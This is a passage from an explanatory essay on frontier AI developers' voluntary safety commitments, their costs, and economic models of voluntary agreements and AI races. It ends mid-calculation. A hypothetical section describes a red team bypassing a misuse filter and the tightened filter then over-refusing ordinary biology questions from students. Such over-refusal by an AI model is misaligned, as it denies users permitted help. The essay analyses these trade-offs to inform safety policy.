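# What safety measures cost frontier AI developers, and which voluntary commitments survive a race

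## What developers have promised and what each promise asks of them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, these companies have publicly promised to test their models, to guard them against misuse and theft, and in some versions to stop work if the danger becomes greater than their protections can handle. The promises address severe risks: a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, help attackers break into computer systems, or act outside its developer's control.

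Most of these promises are industry self-regulation, meaning that firms set rules for their own conduct where no law does, either alone or in a voluntary program that a government or an industry body organises. The obvious weakness of self-regulation is that keeping a promise can put a firm at a disadvantage to rivals that promised nothing, and in a fast-moving market a delay of a few weeks can matter. Some promises will therefore be much easier to keep than others.

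### The main pledges

The first large joint pledge came in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts; share information about risks; protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); let outsiders report flaws; label AI-generated content; publish what their systems can and cannot do; study harms to society; and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The list sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out the same day that the commitments also did not settle who would audit the companies or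 hold them accountable. The Biden administration announced alongside the promises that it was drafting an executive order and would seek legislation, so the companies signed with some prospect of binding rules.

Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made more demanding commitments. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below them, and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they give their reasons in public, and they may withhold details that would expose sensitive commercial information out of proportion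 to the public benefit.

A safety framework is a company's own policy on severe risks. Its central feature, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), is that the developer commits in advance to take particular safety measures when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the first company published such a policy in September 2023. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments and twelve had published a framework.

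Developers have continued to make joint pledges. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to assess their models before release, as Zhang and colleagues recount. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, independent audits and review by a board-level committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody had announced a means of enforcing it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). In December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles III, several developers accepted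 ten "Dumfries House Principles", described as principles for responsible development in LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### The if-then form

The most substantive promises mostly take the same form. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes it roughly as a commitment to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or further development if the company needs time to put them in place. The primer calls the triggering capability a tripwire. These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can sign the same one. Someone who expects the capability next year thinks the company will soon have to build serious protections, while someone who expects it never to arrive thinks the company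 will only have to pay for some tests.

A hypothetical company, Larch, has one if-then commitment in its framework. If a model can coach a person without specialist training through making a biological weapon, Larch must have two protections in place before releasing it. Its safeguards must reliably stop determined users from getting that help, and its security must make it very unlikely that a criminal group could steal the weights.

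Larch finishes training a model in March and hopes to sell it in April. Its staff begin with a quick test of four hundred questions about laboratory work, which takes three days. The questions are deliberately easier than the tripwire, so a low score would rule out the danger, since a model that cannot answer them would be a poor coach for a novice. The model outscores human specialists. Larch therefore cannot rule out the danger, but the score does not show that the danger is real, so the company runs a slower test. It recruits sixty volunteers with no laboratory training and has them attempt harmless procedures that resemble the difficult ones. All of them can use a search engine, and half can also use the model. After eight weeks, the volunteers with the model have completed 30% of the tasks and the others 18%.

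Nobody at Larch is sure whether this counts as crossing the threshold, but its framework, like some real ones, requires the protections once a model comes close. Engineers add a filter that reads questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, gets around it in two days. The engineers tighten the filter, and the red team then fails to get past it for two weeks, but the filter also starts blocking ordinary biology questions from university students. Meanwhile, a security review finds that too many employees can copy the model's weights, and fixing this will take until August. In June, before that work is finished, a rival launches a comparable model.

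Under the framework, Larch's release waits until August. What Larch's board actually does is another matter.

### Five groups of measures and what they cost

Larch incurred nearly every kind of expense a real framework can bring. The measures fall into five groups: publishing documents, running evaluations, misuse safeguards, security of model weights, and conditional pauses. METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks shows roughly how common each is, but it covers the texts of December 2025, and some have changed since. For instance, it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1.

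Publishing is the least burdensome commitment. A company has to write a framework, explain revisions to it, and report test results when it releases a model. This takes time from policy staff, lawyers and some researchers, but doesn't delay the model much. A less visible burden is that journalists, regulators and rivals can later quote a published threshold back at the company. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain provisions on accountability and on how the company will update the policy.

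Evaluations take skilled people, computing power and time, and how much they take depends heavily on how seriously the company treats them. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes methods ranging from question sets, which are quick, to laboratory studies with human participants, which are slow and expensive and were not the main method in 2024. Testing a model's full ability takes more work, because a model that looks harmless under one set of prompts may perform much better with different prompts, extra training or more tools. A fair test therefore needs researchers who are good at getting strong performance out of models, and the company presumably has other work for them. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's count specify when or how often the company will test, but only seven commit to drawing out the model's full ability.

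Developers pay for misuse safeguards after release, and the cost grows with use. These safeguards keep users from getting dangerous help: training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, checking accounts, and restricting access. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rates content filters as very effective against misuse but says they need extra computing power. Lost sales are another cost. A filter that blocks a harmless request (a false refusal) irritates paying customers, and an identity check may send them elsewhere. How much of this a company must accept depends partly on the technology. In 2024 the Carnegie primer still listed as an open problem how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without also refusing nearly everything else. All twelve frameworks include safeguards of this kind.

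Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover weight security, which mostly requires staff and causes inconvenience. A thief with a copy of the weights can strip out the model's refusals, so every other safeguard on a dangerous model depends on keeping the weights secure, and a single weakness in that security can undo the rest. Companies have to hire security engineers, restrict access, and accept that their own researchers will work more slowly. Anthropic, quoted in the same primer, said that its security team and several others "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for its next tier of protections. A strict rule would be far harder on a company whose business is to give weights away, since it would forbid the product altogether. But weights are also a developer's most valuable property, and a firm would spend a good deal on guarding them even if bioweapons were not a concern.

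Under a conditional pause, a company promises to hold back a release, or to stop training, if a stated danger appears before the protections do. The promise costs nothing while models stay below the threshold. Once the pause takes effect, the company loses revenue from the delayed model for as long as the delay lasts and keeps paying for staff and data centres, while competitors sell to its customers. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight, but some are firmer than others. As Bengio and colleagues tabulate them, Meta's framework called for no release at "high" risk and an end to development at "critical" risk, while Google DeepMind's 2024 text, quoted in the Carnegie primer, left the company free to put work on hold "or implement additional protocols". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier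 Safety Frameworks*, found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major steps like pausing in most of the twelve frameworks, often with no indication of who makes the final decision.

### When a firm keeps its word

In June, Larch's board has to decide whether to keep its commitment, and any firm that has made a similar one faces the same choice. A firm keeps a commitment as long as its own gain from doing so, plus the penalty it can expect for breaking it, exceeds its own cost for the measure plus the competitive position it gives up.

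Private gain is what the firm itself gets from the measure, such as customers who want a dependable product, employees who would rather work somewhere careful, and protection against theft of its model weights. It includes society's benefit from avoiding a catastrophe only to the extent that the firm shares in that benefit. The expected penalty is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Breaking most of the pledges above brings no fine, only embarrassment or a regulator's loss of patience. The chance of even that depends on whether outsiders can tell that a firm has broken its pledge. If they can't, the expected penalty is very small, which is one reason loose wording matters. Stelling and colleagues concluded that current frameworks are so vague that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept them.

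On the other side, private cost is the staff, computing power, delay and lost sales already described. Competitive position is the term most specific to a race and the least stable. Nobody loses ground if every developer waits eight weeks for a laboratory study, but a developer that waits alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to the others, and it loses more when they are close behind. The same commitment can therefore be easy to keep one year and ruinous the next. Companies know this, and the Carnegie primer suggests that early voluntary commitments include an "escape clause" allowing a company to stop complying if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models, which makes the promise depend on competitive position. The primer also warns against expecting voluntary commitments, in the long run, to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

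This comparison is closer to bookkeeping than to a theory, because one could always count a founder's conscience as "private gain", and then no behaviour could contradict it. The comparison is useful only where there is separate evidence on the size of each term.

### Four fates of a commitment

When a commitment comes under strain, there are four possible outcomes, and developers usually have quieter options than breaking it openly.

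Larch may keep its promise. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers were in roughly the same position during 2025. Each had a new model that had set off an early warning or that it could not show to be below a threshold, and each applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

The company may reword its commitment. This can be legitimate, since the Seoul signatories reserved the right to revise their approach and the early frameworks were admittedly drafts. But Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider can't easily tell such revisions from improvements.

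A company may make a promise and then not fulfill it. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten months after the deadline for the Seoul commitments, METR counted twenty signatories and twelve frameworks, which implies at least eight more cases. I expect this to be the most common outcome for promises that are easy to make and have no deadline or inspector.

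A company may also withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it removed the promise to pause from its framework. Anthropic still paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But without the promise, outsiders can't count on a pause beforehand.

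Whether a commitment is likely to survive is a separate question from whether it is worth having. A promise to publish a framework is easy to keep and should last for years, but the framework may contain very little. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found a median of 18% and a high of 34%. (They scored what the companies had written down, which may be more or less than what the companies do.) A promise to stop training a dangerous model could prevent a disaster, but a company has the most reason to drop it when it applies. Still, the promises that are hardest to keep aren't necessarily the most valuable. Publishing a framework takes little effort and can make a later retreat visible. A pause by one careful company might mainly hand the lead to less careful ones.

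## Economic models of why firms keep voluntary promises

In the 1990s, governments signed hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluting industries, and economists tried to explain why a profit-seeking firm would agree to spend money on cleaner air. In most of their models, the firm either avoids something worse, usually a law, or gains something in return, often a better reputation. Both explanations apply to AI developers, with some changes.

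### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, gave a widely cited version of the first explanation. A regulator offers a firm a deal: clean up by a certain amount, and the government won't seek a law. If the firm refuses, the legislature may or may not pass a mandate. The firm is comparing a certain cost with a gamble. Its rule, as SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions* sets it out, is to accept if

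V ≤ p × M

where V is the cost of the voluntary measure, M is the cost of obeying the mandate, and p is the probability that the mandate comes.

Suppose a law on misuse safeguards would cost Larch $10 million a year, and its lawyers put the chance of such a law at 30%. Refusing the deal then has an expected cost of $3 million a year, so Larch will accept any voluntary measure that costs up to that amount. If the chance rises to 50%, the limit is $5 million. At 10% it is $1 million, and at zero Larch does nothing. The danger of Larch's model affects this calculation only if it makes legislators more likely to act.

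Those figures slightly understate what the public gets, because a firm that chooses its own methods can often provide the same protection for less. If a unit of protection would cost Larch $2 million under a mandate but $1.5 million by its own methods, $3 million buys two units instead of one and a half. An earlier paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli 1997), found that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides, but under a weak threat that agreement may require very little of the firm. Larch would pay at most $3 million, and the regulator may settle for less because it faces a 70% chance of getting no law at all.

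The model describes a firm deciding whether to accept a deal, but the same calculation should apply when the firm later decides whether to keep it. If Larch takes on a $3 million measure and the chance of a law then drops to 10%, it is paying three times what the promise is worth to it. It won't necessarily drop every measure, because money already spent on a security system can't be recovered and only the upkeep counts. A firm is much more likely to abandon a conditional pause, since nearly all of the cost is still to come when it has to decide.

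### Where the threat comes from

Segerson and Miceli treated p, the probability of a mandate, as fixed, but firms can change it, most obviously by lobbying. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, modelled it as the outcome of a lobbying contest. If Larch can cut the chance of a law from 30% to 10% by spending $500,000, its expected cost of refusing the deal is $1.5 million, including the lobbying. The most it will pay for a voluntary measure therefore falls by half.

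A firm can also weaken the threat of a law by providing some of the law's benefits early. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a firm that acts before the regulator decides how hard to push for a law. If a law would be worth 100 to society and the firm has already provided 40 of that, the regulator can gain only 60 by pushing, so it pushes less and p falls. Early action improves welfare if a law is the regulator's only tool, but reduces it if the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, because they then bargain under a weaker threat. A safety framework that a developer publishes before any law exists could weaken the threat in the same way, whatever the developer's motives.

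Sometimes the threat of legislation is weak. *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2004) points out that American agencies cannot make credible threats because they depend on Congress for new laws. The economist Thomas Lyon, writing in *Regulation* (2003), gives the example of the Clinton administration, which proposed an energy tax in early 1993, dropped it by June after fierce opposition, and later that year presented a plan built on subsidies and voluntary programs. On this view, a government's request for voluntary pledges can be a sign that p, the probability of legislation, is low. Lyon adds that an industry has more reason to fight a bill if it expects a mild voluntary program to follow the bill's defeat.

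### Why some firms pay and others don't

A threat to regulate a whole industry also gives firms a reason to free-ride, because if enough of them act to prevent the law, the others escape it without paying. Dawson and Segerson (2003) found in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that voluntary agreements can survive this free-riding.

The model begins with two identical factories. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns a profit of 100. Cutting emissions costs the square of the cut, so a cut of 2 units costs 4 and a cut of 4 units costs 16. The government wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16, and will tax both factories at 4 per unit emitted if they miss that target. Under the tax, each would cut its emissions to 8 and earn 64. One factory's profit under each combination of choices is as follows:

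| | The other factory joins | The other factory stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **This factory joins** | 96 | 84 |
| **This factory stays out** | 100 | 64 |

A factory does better by staying out if the other joins (100 against 96), but by joining if the other stays out (84 against 64), because paying for the whole cut costs less than the tax. So exactly one factory joins. It meets the target by cutting 4 units at a cost of 16, whereas two cuts of 2 units would have cost 8 in total.

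The same arithmetic works for ten factories with a target of 80. If four join, each cuts 5 units and earns 75, which beats the 64 it would earn under the tax. If one of the four leaves, the remaining three would earn only about 56 each by meeting the target alone. They would rather pay the tax, so the one that left also earns 64 instead of 75. A group of five is less stable, because any one of the five can leave and the other four will still meet the target. Four factories therefore make the cuts, and the other six earn 100 without cutting anything. Dawson and Segerson prove that, in general, the group that meets the target is the smallest one for which doing so is worthwhile.

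With ten factories, a worse outcome is possible in which none joins, because no single factory can meet the target and so none has a reason to start alone. Talking helps, at least in the laboratory. *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments in which the outcome depended critically on how severe the threatened tax was and whether participants could communicate.

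How far this applies to AI depends on the promise. Lawmakers might be satisfied once the best-known developers publish frameworks, so smaller developers could skip the work and still avoid a law. That could be one reason some Seoul signatories were slow to publish a framework, though a shortage of staff would also explain it. Misuse safeguards are different, because a criminal needs only one unguarded model and extra care at Anthropic can't make up for carelessness elsewhere. If the joint target is that no widely available model helps people make weapons, every developer has to take part. In the economic model, this requirement can hold the group together, since any defection leads to a law that binds everyone, including the defector. But it also means that a single developer that doubts the law will come, or doesn't mind it, can cause the agreement to fail.

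The environmental models also leave out most of the harm that rivals can do. Dawson and Segerson assume that effects through the product market are small because pollution control is a small part of production costs, even in dirty industries. A free-rider in their model saves money but doesn't take the other firm's customers. *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches To Food Safety* (Segerson 1998) finds that a firm certain to face a mandate will always act voluntarily first, because acting early costs no more and earns goodwill. But pausing early can easily cost more than waiting for a law, because the law would stop Larch's rivals as well. If an eight-week delay costs Larch $10 million when everyone delays and $25 million when it delays alone, Larch should wait for the law even if the law is certain. The threat of regulation works best for measures that cost about the same whatever rivals do,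 such as publishing a framework or running standard tests.

### What a firm gets back without a law

Segerson's paper on food safety also covers a firm that faces no prospect of regulation. Such a firm will take a precaution if the extra revenue plus the reduction in its expected accident losses at least equals the cost. Suppose an accident would cost the firm $100 million, and a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of one from 5% to 2%. The safeguard then reduces expected losses by $3 million a year. If it also brings in $1 million a year from new customers, the firm will spend up to $4 million a year on it.

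The firm saves the $3 million from avoided accidents only if it would have had to pay for them. Victims may be unable to prove who harmed them, or the firm may not have enough money to compensate them. A company worth $10 billion loses no more in a $1 trillion catastrophe than in a $10 billion one, so liability can encourage protection against ordinary, traceable harm much better than protection against disasters.

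Customers pay for safety only if they can tell whether they are getting it. Segerson uses a standard distinction between goods that buyers can judge before purchase, goods they can judge only after use, and "credence goods", which they can't judge even then. Buyers soon notice whether a coding assistant deletes their files, so reliability can earn a developer money, but they can't see whether a filter would stop a determined bioweapon maker or whether a thief could copy the model's weights. Reputation sometimes helps. Cavaliere's *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (1999) showed that a firm with no reason to provide quality in a single sale may do so over repeated sales to build a good name. But bioweapon safeguards mostly protect people who aren't the customers, a problem Segerson notes in the case of pollution, so even a buyer who understood the filter perfectly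 might choose the product that refuses fewer requests.

Some measures save money. Lyon describes a project at a Dow Chemical plant in Michigan that cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. The environmental group behind it then invited 65 other firms to try something similar, and none accepted, so the prospect of savings evidently doesn't always persuade managers. Where a measure does pay for itself, the firm should keep it up for as long as the savings last, with or without a promise. With security for model weights, each extra layer eventually costs more than the losses the firm expects it to prevent, and the firm then needs another reason to add it.

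Regulators can offer gentler treatment, such as fewer inspections or faster permits. This could support promises to test models and share the results with officials, but only where developers already face burdensome rules that regulators can relax. Even in heavily regulated industries, the offer has limited appeal. Nash found that the government environmental programs with the most regulatory relief tended to have the fewest members.

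A firm may also want a law that it can meet more cheaply than its rivals. DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and its margins were low. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, it volunteered to stop production by 1999. Lyon argues that this showed regulators that a phase-out was affordable, and governments soon tightened the international treaty. DuPont gained the most because it led in substitutes. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards could likewise profit from a rule that requires them. The incentive disappears if rivals catch up or legislators lose interest, and it gives the developer no reason to promise anything it does badly.

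### Sharing a good name

Outsiders have little reason to believe a company that announces its own good behaviour, and the company can quietly change its policy. Joining a program with common rules may be more convincing. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, analyse such programs as clubs in the economist's sense, meaning that members share a benefit that outsiders can't use, and one member's use of it doesn't leave less for the others. Here the benefit is the program's reputation, and the main burden of membership is following the rules.

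A voluntary program's rules have to be strict enough to impress people and cheap enough to follow that firms will join. A larger program is better known, which makes membership more valuable, but a program that admits every firm does little to identify the careful ones. Some programs address this by awarding grades, such as LEED's silver, gold and platinum ratings for green buildings.

Members can also join and then ignore the rules. Potoski and Prakash list three remedies: outside audits, publication of the results, and penalties. Their earlier book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, gives two conditions for a club to work. Monitoring and enforcement must be credible, and regulators, customers and others who deal with the members must believe the rules lead to something worthwhile, because otherwise they won't reward the members.

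The organiser can cheat too, by setting strict standards to earn a good reputation and then weakening them, because reputations change slowly. Potoski and Prakash expect outsiders to be especially suspicious of programs that an industry runs for itself. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning would face this suspicion. Firms worry instead that the organiser will tighten the rules once leaving has become difficult.

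A club of AI developers could plausibly sustain promises that an auditor can check at moderate cost, such as publishing test results or meeting a security standard. It would struggle to sustain a pause, because the most it can take away from a member is the benefit of the club's reputation, and a developer about to lose its best customers to a rival may decide to give that up.

### Firms that act from conviction

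Some managers clearly care about more than profit, which the models above leave out. Fleckinger and Glachant describe a line of research in which workers, managers and shareholders have their own values and reward companies that share them. The models need little change to cover employees and investors. If good researchers would leave a careless laboratory, being careful is profitable in the same way as it is with customers, but it stops being profitable if those researchers have nowhere better to go.

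The prediction changes more if managers will give up profit for their beliefs. Suppose Larch's directors would spend $2 million a year on safeguards simply because they think it is right. The rule becomes V ≤ p × M + W, where W is that $2 million. With a 30% chance of a $10 million mandate, Larch will now accept measures costing up to $5 million, and if the threat disappears it will still spend $2 million.

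We can tell the explanations apart by seeing what happens when a threatened law becomes less likely. Promises that firms keep out of fear of the law should then weaken, while those they keep out of conviction should survive. Who signs is less informative because, as Brouhle and colleagues caution, firms already inclined to behave well are the most likely to join.

W is also limited, because owners can replace directors who give up too much profit, and a company that is falling behind has less profit to give up. If directors will give up $2 million a year out of conviction, that will pay for a good deal of testing but not for a pause that costs $25 million. Conviction can also lead directors to drop a pause, if they believe the world is safer with their own company in the lead.

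## Models of how a race changes spending on safety

In the pollution models, a factory that cuts its emissions spends money but keeps its customers. A careful AI developer may also finish later than its rivals, and economists have built separate models of this problem. These models disagree on some points that matter for voluntary promises, including whether it helps for developers to know how far ahead their rivals are.

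### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the simplest model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures hostility between teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

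Suppose Larch has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival, Alder, has 0.6. Both know these figures, and hostility is 1, so losing is worth nothing to Alder. If Larch chose a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.4. Alder would cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to beat that, because an almost one-in-five chance of success is better than losing. Larch therefore has to lower its safety until Alder gives up. At 0.3, Alder could draw level only by taking no precautions at all, so Larch wins, but with a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

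If hostility is 0.5, Larch can keep a safety level of 0.6 without giving Alder a reason to overtake it. Alder could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. Losing has the same expected payoff, because Larch succeeds 60% of the time and Alder then gets half the benefit. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1. If a rival catches up, a safety promise that the leader could keep when its lead was large can therefore put it at risk of being overtaken, even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

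Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when capabilities vary at random. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, with hostility at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1 unless the column says otherwise:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Two teams, hostility 0.5 | Two teams, capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability, even its own** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
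| **Only its own** | 67% | 83% | 56% | 33% |
| **Everyone's** | 67% | 83% | 42% | 42% |

Danger usually rises with the number of teams and always falls as hostility between them falls. The last column covers a technology in which skill matters more and cutting corners helps less, so teams cut fewer corners. The rows show, surprisingly, that the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when they need to take a risk. If that were true of AI developers, publishing test results could make the race more dangerous by showing rivals how close they are.

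People seem to respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe and advance one step, or Unsafe and advance one and a half. Unsafe also paid more but raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Raising it from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose Unsafe. The opponent's previous move was a much better predictor, since players tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than those ahead, though this pattern was statistically weaker. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, and each player's risk was private,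 unlike the risk of a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that seeing a rival neglect safety would weaken a developer's safety commitment more than new evidence of danger would strengthen it.

### Cheaper computing and more competitors

Armstrong and colleagues treat a team's capability as a gift of nature. Real developers buy much of theirs, in the form of computing power. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. They assume that a more capable system may also be harder to make safe, and use the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one. Their two equations are roughly

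odds of avoiding disaster = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

where θ is the size of the safety tax. The other letters describe how productive each kind of spending is.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that quadrupling either kind of spending doubles its direct effect. If chips become cheaper and Larch doubles its computing for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19% with a light safety tax (θ = 0.5) but worsen by 16% with a heavy one (θ = 1.5). The effect reverses at θ = α/β, which is 1 here. Above that point, cheaper computing makes a race between equal developers more dangerous, so a promise to devote a fixed share of computing power to safety would give less and less protection as models improve.

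Jensen and colleagues also looked at what happens when someone subsidises one developer's computing. A large enough subsidy makes the race very safe, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to be careful. Small subsidies are less reliable. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival can raise the total risk, because the rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up the difference. (They checked these results by computer for many combinations of values, without proving them in general.)

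*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a starker trade-off, in which each firm has limited resources and cannot spend on safety what it spends on speed. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected losses from reaching AGI exceed the expected gains.

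It can be rational for Larch to race to build a system that will probably cause a disaster. Suppose advanced AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 200, and a 40% chance of working and paying the winner 100. Arriving first is then worth 40 − 120, or −80. If a rival arrives first, Larch faces the same danger with no chance of the prize, so losing is worth −120. Larch would prefer that nobody build the system, but if somebody is going to, Larch would rather be first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result, in which a catastrophe that hits both racers equally does not affect either one's decision about whether to go first.

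Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments than this example suggests. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This depends heavily on the commitment being convincing, and a safety framework is weak in this sense if the company that wrote it can rewrite it at any time.

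### When rivals can slow down together

In the models so far, firms choose once. Real developers watch one another and can change course, so they can reward restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than either firm's top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does.

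Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, profits grow by about 10% a year. If both pace, they grow by about 5%. Pacing together therefore costs each firm about 5% a year in growth, and what happens depends on the yearly risk of disaster from racing:

- Below 5%, both firms earn more by racing, so they race.
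- Above 10%, racing without restraint is no longer stable. If Larch slows to the safe pace while Alder keeps racing, Larch gives up about 10% a year in growth (half of its 20%), and the safety it gains is worth more.
- Between 5% and 10%, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither wants to be the only one. They may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other.

The two limits are (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, a is a firm's gain from its own progress, and b is its loss from its rival's progress.

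A voluntary promise could do the most good in the middle range, by persuading each firm that the other will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this range each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other stops. Faster safety research also helps, because each firm then gives up less by pacing. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, the limits in the example would fall to 1% and 2%.

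The example assumes fairly slow growth, and a fast-growing market would make mutual restraint much harder. If development moved profits ten times as fast, the limits would be ten times as high, and firms wouldn't pace at all until racing carried roughly a 40% chance of disaster each year. The firms in the example count only their own lost profits, so directors who also cared about everyone else would accept pacing at a lower level of danger.

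Secrecy makes pacing even harder to sustain. A firm that keeps its best models private can race for a while before its rival notices, and by then it has a lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the original figures and a 15% annual discount rate, implies that pacing can survive a detection delay of up to about two years if the danger is 6% a year, and about eight years if it is 8%. Faster growth would shorten both periods. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could reduce the delay. In their *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops can't start again, very poor monitoring can lead both firms to race until disaster is certain.

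Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information, because the teams in their model can't respond to each other's choices. A team that knows a rival's position uses it only to decide how much safety to give up. A firm that can respond may instead learn that its rival has slowed down, and slow down too. Jensen and colleagues cite a third model, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners nearly guarantees victory. Frontier developers release models several times a year and follow each other closely, so the models with repeated choices seem more realistic. On balance, openness probably helps developers keep their promises, but only where a developer that sees a rival show restraint has a reason to do the same.

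### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a delay must improve safety before a racing company will accept it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, so in the baseline it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, which would wipe out every lab. Gan assumes that at full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

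Suppose there are three equal labs. Each will be worth $1 billion if there is no catastrophe, and one of them will also win a $3 billion prize for commercial leadership. Larch has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so its stake is worth $2 billion. If it arrives a month later than planned, it loses money in two ways:

- Money that arrives a month later is worth 0.25% less, which costs Larch $5 million.
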